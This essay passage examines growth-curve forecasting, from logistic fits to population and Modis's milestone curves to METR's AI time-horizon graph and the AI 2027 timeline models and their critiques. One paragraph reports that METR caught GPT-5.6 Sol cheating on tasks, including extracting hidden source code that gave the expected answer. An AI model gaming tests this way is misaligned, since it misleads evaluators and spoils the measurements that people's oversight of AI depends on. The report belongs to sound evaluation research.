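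The growth rate offers another way to look for the ceiling. In a 1925 address, partly reprinted in Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997), the British statistician Udny Yule showed that the percentage growth rate of a logistic falls in a straight line as the quantity rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. But a growth rate that starts at 3% is still 2.7% when the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling, and ordinary ups and downs can hide a change that small.

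Yule also pointed out that a population whose percentage growth rate keeps rising (superexponential growth) cannot be on a simple logistic curve, because on that curve the rate falls from the start. He suggested that such a population might be moving from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when a farming country builds industry. This is close to Hanson's later account of world output as a series of eras.

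Estimates of the ceiling can be very far off. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from the time of Christ to 2000, and the curve levelled off at 1.75 trillion people around 2700. He put the uncertainty at up to ±75%, which still implies a ceiling of at least about 440 billion. In his fit to the data since 1950, population approaches a stable level of around 9 billion in 2040.

### The American population

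The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve for populations in 1838 and later named it, but other researchers forgot his work. The American biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed arrived at the same formula independently in 1920. They assumed that a population grows in proportion to its size and to the land's unused capacity to support more people. Their curve for the United States passed exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and levelled off at 197 million.

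Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with three later censuses. The forecast was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They then fitted a new curve to all the data up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table compares both curves, in millions, with the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

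| Census | 1920 curve | 1940 curve | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 (fitted) | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 (fitted) | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The new curve fitted the sixteen censuses up to 1940 better than the old one, with a typical error of 0.9 million people compared with 1.4 million, but it did worse on every later census. The depression of the 1930s had temporarily held down births and immigration, which made the population appear to be nearing a ceiling when the curve was refitted. The population passed 184 million in about 1962 and 197 million in about 1967, and it is now about 342 million.

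Pearl and Reed were not relying on early data, since their own curve put the population at 47% of its ceiling in 1910. Their forecast failed because conditions changed, with a baby boom after the Second World War and much more immigration after 1965. They had always said that the curve would hold only if nothing seriously altered the conditions of growth, and that they would calculate a new one if something did. This condition is reasonable, but it means that no census could have refuted the theory.

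The American ceiling is no easier to estimate today. The Texas A&M page fits a logistic curve to the counts from 1790 to 2000, with a ceiling of 442.5 million and an initial growth rate of 2.17% a year. Given that initial rate, a ceiling can be calculated from a single year's growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) reports growth of 0.2% in 2021, 1.0% in 2024 and 0.5% in the year to July 2025. Those rates imply ceilings of about 366, 631 and 444 million. The estimate rose by about 70% and then fell by about 30% within four years, mainly because migration changed.

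### Price's "scientific doomsday"

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, based his limit on the size of the population rather than on a fitted curve. Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* reports that Price's 1963 book, *Little Science, Big Science*, found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Science had grown about 100,000-fold, and Price argued that it could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At his rates, a hundredfold rise takes 66 to 100 years. "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant," he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*.

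This argument is much stronger than one based on a fitted ceiling, since the number of scientists cannot exceed the number of people. It resembles the limit that the birth rate placed on the 1960 population equation. But it gives only a latest possible date for the slowdown. Price also made the bolder claim that the slowdown had already begun. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he took the shortage of scientists, the unmanageable literature and the size of research budgets as signs of it.

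Price was largely right that science's share of people and money would level off. The review put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the American labour force. If their number had kept doubling every 15 years, they would now make up about 15% of the labour force. Research and development spending was between 2% and 3% of American output in the early 1960s and is about 3.5% now.

The number of publications did not level off. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) estimated growth from the works that later papers cite, and found that the rate had risen to 8% or 9% a year by 2010. This method probably exaggerates recent growth, because researchers cite new papers far more than old ones. Direct counts of publications in the main databases give a long-run average of about 4% a year, or a doubling every 17 years. Price's doubling time was shorter, at 10 to 15 years, but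 even at the 4% rate the number of papers published each year has risen about twelvefold since 1963. Part of the growth came from countries that published little in Price's time, above all China, which now publishes more papers than any other country.

### Huebner's peak of innovation in 1873

Price thought science would run short of people, whereas Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, thought the world was running short of things to invent. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since, and American patents per person peaked in about 1915. Huebner concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and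 95% in 2038. He extended his curve and expected innovation per person to fall to the level of the Dark Ages in 2024.

Huebner did not expect a new Dark Age, because there are far more people now. His rate for 2005 was about seven innovations per billion people a year, the same as in 1600. With some 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, the total rose more than tenfold, from about four innovations a year to 45.

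A reference book is also a poor source for such a ratio, because its editors have limited space and cannot list five times as many events for a period in which five times as many people lived. Dividing a nearly fixed number of entries by a growing population produces a decline whether or not people have become less inventive. The same selection habits that make milestones seem to speed up can therefore make innovation seem to slow down when an author divides by population.

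John Smart, a futurist who led the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied in the same journal that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and technical systems, where people hardly notice it. A new car contains thousands of improvements that no history book lists. His argument is plausible, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems now produce are a clear example of innovation by machines. But if most innovations are hidden, counting them can't show whether he is right.

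Patents provide a better test, because the patent office still counts them. Americans received about 250 patents per million people in 2005 and about 510 in 2019, more than the 430 or so in 1915. Changes in law and company strategy explain some of the rise, but the rate roughly doubled after Huebner used patents as evidence of decline. Nobody has repeated his count of events for 2024. His underlying idea that each advance now takes more people has held up better, since many economists also conclude that new ideas are getting harder to find.

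### Modis and the peak of complexity

Theodore Modis, whose milestone lists other writers used as evidence for a singularity, has argued since 2002 that they point to a slowdown. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to measure how much complexity each of 28 milestones had added to the world. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, since he had chosen only the greatest. With importance fixed,

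complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone.

On his list, the next entry came 123 years after the Industrial Revolution and 45 years after nuclear energy and DNA, so nuclear energy and DNA added 2.7 times as much complexity as the Industrial Revolution.

Modis plotted these values against the milestone's number on the list, 1 to 27, instead of against its date. On a calendar axis the curve would be flat for billions of years and then almost vertical. He fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth per step of a logistic. It rises almost exponentially, peaks at the logistic's midpoint and then falls as it rose. Each curve gives the complexity of future milestones, and since complexity is a constant divided by the gap, each also gives their dates. Counted from the Internet milestone in 1995, they are:

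| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The 2002 paper itself gives 2038 and 2083 for the first two logistic dates because Modis counted the first gap from 2000 instead of 1995.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random errors would make the data miss the curve by at least this much if the curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, so the test rejects neither. The two curves differ noticeably only at the last gap, from 1950 to 1995. The exponential gives 29 years, the logistic gives 42, and the actual gap was 45. Because few of his sources covered the twentieth century, Modis had assigned the margin of error for that gap arbitrarily. In his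 2012 chapter he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" and relied more on the forecasts.

On the exponential trend, five new milestones should have occurred by 2021. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reported that none had, only many smaller events that did not compare with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Modis was judging his own forecast, and someone else might have counted smartphones as a milestone. However, the gaps between milestones on the exponential shrink so fast that infinitely many should have occurred by about 2023, so the exponential fails whoever judges the milestones.

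The logistic did better, but not as well as Modis suggests. He had proposed that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields, but then decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years early. That made the gap after the Internet 28 years, which is closer to the logistic's forecast of 38 than to the exponential's 13. But Modis had not said in advance how large a miss would count against the logistic.

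Modis fitted the curve again to a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and now expects the next one in 2050 to 2052 and another between 2085 and 2092. The 2002 curve put the peak of complexity at about 1990. The new fit puts it three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or in about 2016. The curve's limit on the total complexity the world can ever accumulate has risen by about 40%. Modis also changed his list, so the new milestone does not account for all of this. Still, the estimated peak moved 26 years later in a little over twenty years, just as the predicted date of infinite population kept moving later once growth had slowed.

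The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Modis defends this assumption on the ground that each one was great enough to reshape everything that followed. But there is no independent measure of importance, and if AI were twice as important as the others, the same curve would put the next milestone in about 2080 instead of 2052. The method also makes the complexity of each milestone depend on what comes later. Because AI arrived in 2023 instead of 2033, the Internet by this method added about a third more complexity than Modis had forecast.

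The forecasts slow down because a bell curve is symmetrical, so the gaps between milestones must lengthen after the peak much as they shortened before it. In the 2002 forecast they grow from 38 years to 508 within six milestones, and Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life. Yakovenko's forecast of a falling world population also depends on symmetry. The milestones show no slowdown yet, since the latest gap, 28 years, is the shortest on the list.

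Modis uses a physical analogy to argue that the human world will pass through a peak of complexity. When cream mixes into coffee, the cup is simple to describe at the start, when the cream lies on top, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform. It is most complex in between, with swirls of both. But the cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, and the analogy doesn't explain why the peak should come now instead of in a million years. When Modis tried his method on another author's list of 13 transitions in evolution, the peak fell in about 1860, which he called exceptionally good agreement with 1990.

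### Whether every exponential is an early S-curve

Modis claims more broadly that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of some S-curve. This must be right in the sense that nothing grows forever in a finite world. Kurzweil accepts it, but expects the limits to matter only after the singularity.

To turn the claim into a forecast, Modis needs to know how far away the ceiling is. *There Will Be No Singularity* argues that a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10% of its final size, just as a small seedling may not survive to become a tree. Once the process passes about 13%, its S-curve differs visibly from an exponential. The paper concludes that anything that already has a serious effect and still looks exponential can grow by a further factor of only 7 to 10. In the 2012 chapter, Modis allows a factor of up to 14.

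Computer chips do not follow this rule. Intel's leading processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, and by then personal computers had already changed office work. A factor of 14 would put the ceiling at about 17 million, but Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The rule seems to work in Modis's examples because he chose the moment of serious effect after he knew, or had assumed, the ceiling.

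His 2012 chapter also contains several forecasts for the following years, which anyone can now check:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users in the United States | no growth beyond 72% of the population | over 90% |
| Internet users outside the US and EU | a ceiling of 33% after ten years | over 60% by 2022 |
| Transistors on a processor | at most 8 times the 2012 level | about 18 times by 2021 |
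| US economic output | slower and slower growth from 2013 | up 34% from 2012 to 2024, after 24% from 2000 to 2012 |
| Life of Windows versions | shorter after Windows XP, which lasted 5 years | 6 years for Windows 10 |

The transistor figure compares Apple's M1 Max laptop processor, which has 57 billion transistors, to the Intel chip Modis used, which had about 3 billion. All five forecasts put the slowdown too early. Modis did expect a second wave of Internet growth in poorer countries, but only after a lull of about a decade.

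He had an earlier success with AIDS, when he fitted an S-curve to deaths from the disease in the United States up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths. The actual share levelled off at a little over 2% around 1995, before new drugs brought it down. Other forecasters had feared much worse. By 1988 the share was already between a third and a half of the way to the ceiling, so the data gave a much better indication of the ceiling than data from early in a curve do.

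Most of the failed forecasts in the table went wrong because a new S-curve started on top of the one that was flattening, as Kurzweil described for computing. Suppose a new technology appears every 20 years and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last. Each technology levels off, but the total grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year, as long as new ones keep appearing. If the intervals between them keep shrinking, the total grows superexponentially. Finding that one technology is nearing its limit is therefore weak evidence that the total will level off.

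This happened even with American oil, a textbook case of logistic growth. If the total amount extracted follows a logistic curve, yearly output can only fall after the midpoint. American output peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and fell for almost four decades. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 13 million in 2024.

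Modis acknowledges that S-curves can stack, but argues that the stack has an S-shaped envelope. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and ended when there were no more to find. Growth is slow between waves, he adds, and the waves get shorter as the envelope nears its ceiling. He calculates that if a company's products change three times as often as they did at their slowest, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. But his figures also give equally short waves when a technology has reached only 13% of its potential, so the inference works only if the forecaster knows that the longest wave has passed. For example, Windows XP looked like the longest wave in 2012, but Windows 10 later outlasted it.

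## Fitting curves to the length of tasks AI can do

Most of the argument over whether AI progress follows an exponential, runaway or S-shaped curve is about one graph, published by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The graph plots each leading system's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, and length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task.

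### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the measure and applied it to 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30. A program scores every attempt.

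METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by people who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks.

Each AI system, equipped with software tools, then attempts each task about eight times. To turn the results into one number, the researchers fit a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

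p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. This is the same logistic formula, but as a function of task length instead of calendar time, so it implies nothing about whether AI progress will level off.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and the formula gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

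A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, not the chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

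### From two seconds to more than half a day

METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper, which includes o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. But o3 was well above that trend, and the 2024 models alone implied a doubling time of 143 days. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

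In January 2026 METR replaced its task set with a larger one that had more long tasks and left out some flawed ones. METR (2026) joined the old and new measurements and got a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, close to the original figure. Recent growth looked faster on the new tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, which analysed the revised data, found growth of about tenfold a year (a doubling about every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024.

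| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66) |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

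After February 2026 the measurements became much less reliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could not give a firm figure for Sol's horizon because the result depended so heavily on how it counted attempts that involved cheating.

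METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remains exponential on tasks that a program can check, and that models are still weaker at work that needs judgment. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But within a year, performance on this kind of task has gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

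### Three rival curves

METR fits an exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The hyperbola was easy to reject because it rises so steeply. A curve of the form K/(t* − t) that passes through GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes reaches infinity less than a day after o3's release. Rejecting it does not rule out milder superexponential growth.

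Forecasters who prefer a superexponential curve have two main reasons. The first is that once tasks are long, doing longer ones may take few new skills. An AI that can manage a one-month project may already have most of the skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one minute to two may require learning to plan. The second is that an AI that can do whatever a skilled person can do, however long the task, has an infinite time horizon by definition, because its success rate never falls to 50%.

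Unlike an infinite population, an infinite horizon is possible for a system of finite ability, because the measure stops being useful once success no longer declines with task length. So if AI comes to match people at tasks of every length, the horizon must grow superexponentially at some stage. This does not show whether the horizon is growing superexponentially now, or how fast its doubling time shrinks.

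In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed. They also proposed a model in which a system's base ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates. They argued that the recent surge came from a new kind of training, which will run into limits of its own. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a firm forecast themselves.

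METR replies that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve hardly constrains its ceiling. A simpler check is that a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. If the horizon passed that point in late 2025, when it was about five hours, it could never exceed about ten. The range for Opus 4.6 extends below ten hours, so that result alone did not rule out the curve. But METR's later results were at or beyond the limit of what its tasks could measure, and its November update still found exponential progress on checkable tasks. An inflection in 2025 is therefore very unlikely for tasks of this kind.

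The more serious alternative to steady acceleration is a piecewise curve made of two exponentials with different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several measures of progress for a break in the trend and found acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* also attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the method takes up a large share of spending on computing. On this view, growth sped up once, when companies expanded a new method, and the doubling time will not keep shrinking.

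### What shrinking doublings add up to

Suppose the current doubling of the horizon takes T months, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before. Then all the doublings together take

T + T(1 − s) + T(1 − s)² + … = T/s.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, s is 0.1 and the doubling times add up to ten times the current one. This sum is finite, unlike that of Adams's square-root phases.

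| Current doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | 5% shorter | 2% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70 months | 140 months | 350 months |
| 4 months | 40 months | 80 months | 200 months |

If the doubling time is four months in December 2026 and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in April 2030. With a shrinkage of 5% the date is August 2033, and with 2% it is August 2043. Researchers know the doubling time fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date by 10% of the remaining time, or four months in the fastest case. The shrinkage is mostly an assumption, and changing it from 10% to 2% makes the wait five times as long.

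The same growth can be written in the form of the 1960 population equation, K/(t* − t)ᵏ. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the exponent k is about 6.6, and if it takes 5% less, k is about 13.5, compared with 0.99 in the population fit. The curve approaches an exponential as k grows, so moderate superexponentials are hard to tell from exponentials.

The published figures show how hard. Three curves can be drawn through GPT-2 at two seconds and o3 at 110 minutes, and extended from there:

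| Curve | Doubling time in April 2025 | Horizon in February 2026 | Horizon in December 2026 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.3 months | 5.3 hours | 16 hours | never |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 4.5 months | 8.5 hours | 51 hours | late 2032 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 3.1 months | 23 hours | 1,640 hours | late 2027 |

METR's range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes all three curves' values for February 2026, though the exponential's is at the very edge. By December the top and bottom curves differ a hundredfold, so even a rough measurement could distinguish between them. But between those dates the horizon passed 16 hours, the limit of what METR's old tasks could measure. The seven years of data before that are compatible with the horizon becoming infinite next year and with it never becoming infinite.

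The choice of curve matters less for the many forecasts that need only a finite threshold. Suppose a system has an 80% horizon of one hour and the current doubling time is four months. Reaching one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. That is 44 months on the exponential, 34 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and 27 months if each takes 10% less. The 17-month gap is large, but much smaller than the difference between reaching an infinite horizon in late 2027 and never reaching one.

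### The AI 2027 timeline model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind it. He and his co-authors later stressed that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

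One of the two timeline models behind the scenario extrapolated the growth of METR's horizon to a level at which AI could do the work of the best programmers. It assigned a probability of a little under one half to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, about the same to exponential growth, and the small remainder to slower growth. It also allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

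In June 2025 the blogger titotal, who works as a physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main target was the superexponential curve. He argued that AI 2027 had given little justification for the 10%, and that the curve becomes infinite within a few years almost regardless of the data fed into it. The arithmetic above supports him. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, every starting horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. A system that starts at 15 minutes reaches one working month, or 167 hours, after about 28 months. A system that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter and too short for any useful task, gets there only 16 months later, so the forecast depends little on the starting horizon.

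He also ran the model backwards and found that it disagreed with METR's record of past systems. He showed that a curve the group had circulated publicly did not come from the model. Several other curves fitted the same few points and gave very different dates.

The authors accepted some of these points, corrected the model and thanked him for the work. They defended the superexponential with the arguments about transferable skills and infinite horizons. They also said that a crude model with explicit assumptions was better than none, and that their forecasts had never rested on the model alone. Their replies justify giving superexponential growth some weight, but the authors gave no measurement of the 10%, which the date depends on.

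Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon does, and researchers disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. In the group's successor model, horizons depend not on the date but on "effective compute", which combines computing power with better software. The group has also added two methods that don't use time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

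All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Their individual forecasts differed much more, although they share a model. Kokotajlo's median for the programmer-replacing AI was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070.

### Forecasts that later models have tested

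The fastest forecasts for 2025 were too high. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with AI 2027's superexponential forecast of four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours suggests an 80% horizon of about an hour at most, so that forecast was at least four times too high.

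Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%. They graded their own predictions, as Modis and Kurzweil did, but their result is more credible than Kurzweil's 86% because they had given numbers in advance and it was unfavorable to them.

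Forecasts made at the start of 2026 were instead too low. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend had implied a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR's original extrapolation, which predicted that AI would reach one-month tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, also looks slow. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about May 2027.

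In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, partly because the revised task set showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, assuming companies go as fast as technically possible.

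The predictions of 2025 were too fast and those of early 2026 too slow, so the results so far favour an exponential whose rate rose around 2024 over both METR's single exponential and AI 2027's original superexponential. A gentler superexponential would also fit, as the table of three curves showed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its forecasts for an AI that can replace human researchers forward to 2027, mainly because of a METR estimate of how much faster AI progress at Anthropic has become, rather than a new time horizon.

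### Which of the old objections apply

Recency bias hardly affects this graph, because METR fixes the tasks and times people on them before it tests a new model, so nobody chooses memorable events after the fact. New results arrive every few months, and only the points before March 2025 were collected retrospectively. Task length also has a unit, unlike Adams's phases of thought, and is measured directly, unlike most figures for ancient population and output.

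A much stronger objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while most real work needs context and judgment. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends with time horizons of very different lengths. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used different tasks and AI estimates of how long they take humans, gave a doubling time of about five months. The choice of tasks therefore affects the horizon in hours much more than the doubling time.

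The writer Ramez Naam disputes even the doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. Converting general benchmark scores into METR's measure gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam put this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did.

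The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from the 80% threshold. Naam's critics pointed out that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If a quarter of them were, no system could succeed on 80%, and its 80% horizon would be zero however capable it was. The 26.7 hours is also a conversion from other scores, not a METR measurement. Naam's evidence on growth covers only four months, which is enough to raise doubts that the trend carries over to ordinary work but too little to establish a slower one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to a related inference, from a graph about software tasks to the claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

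The shortage of long tasks has grown more serious as models have improved. In 2025, according to *How to game the METR plot*, the range that mattered, one to four hours, contained only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. By February 2026 the set had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The remaining five are too few to show the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the range for that length runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the revised set nearly saturated. The November additions should help, but people rarely have time to attempt tasks that take weeks, so more of the human times have to be estimated.

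ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the range around each horizon by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. People failed on nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. These errors mostly shift all the horizons together without changing the slope. A bias that grows with task length would change it, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

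The 2025 trend also rested on only 12 leading systems, most of them from two companies, and all took the same tasks, so their errors are linked. Kwa and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the tasks as well as the attempts. Their 95% range of 166 to 240 days still depends on the assumption that growth is exponential, just as the ±5.5 years in the 1960 paper depended on a particular curve. Twelve points can be enough to estimate the average growth rate well, but they provide little evidence about whether that rate is changing.

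METR's change of method midway had little effect on the long-run trend. When METR ran older models on the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 fell only from 207 to 196 days. The revision did make recent growth look faster, and the forecasters extrapolate recent growth. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its estimates.

The scale itself is a less obvious problem. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the flat stretch in 2023 and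 2024, so some of the speed-up in those years may come from the scale. The flat stretch cannot explain the fast growth since 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. Still, a bend in the graph can come from the tasks instead of the models, and doubling times that shrink by 5% or 10% with each doubling produce only a slight bend.

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR never said in advance which result would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. This is partly fair, since forecasters have shortened the doubling time from seven months to four and kept the exponential. Runchey prefers Johansen and Sornette's wavy formula, which commits the forecaster to a critical date, an exponent between 0 and 1, and waves of a particular frequency. He did not fit it, because METR's series is too short for its seven constants. He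 also says the horizon becomes infinite at the critical date, but with an exponent between 0 and 1 the horizon is still finite then, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. Anyone who thinks doubling times are shrinking could make a simpler commitment by stating the percentage by which each one shrinks and the horizon this implies for a date one year ahead.

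## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Models of AI research give a reason why the doublings in METR's time horizons should keep getting shorter, which fits to the time horizons do not. In these models, AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, so each improvement can bring the next one sooner. This loop is the main theoretical reason to expect a takeoff, a period in which progress becomes much faster. Good described the loop in 1965, and Solomonoff wrote equations for it in 1985. The newer models also account for ideas getting harder to find, which can be enough to stop the acceleration.

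### How AI could restart an old loop

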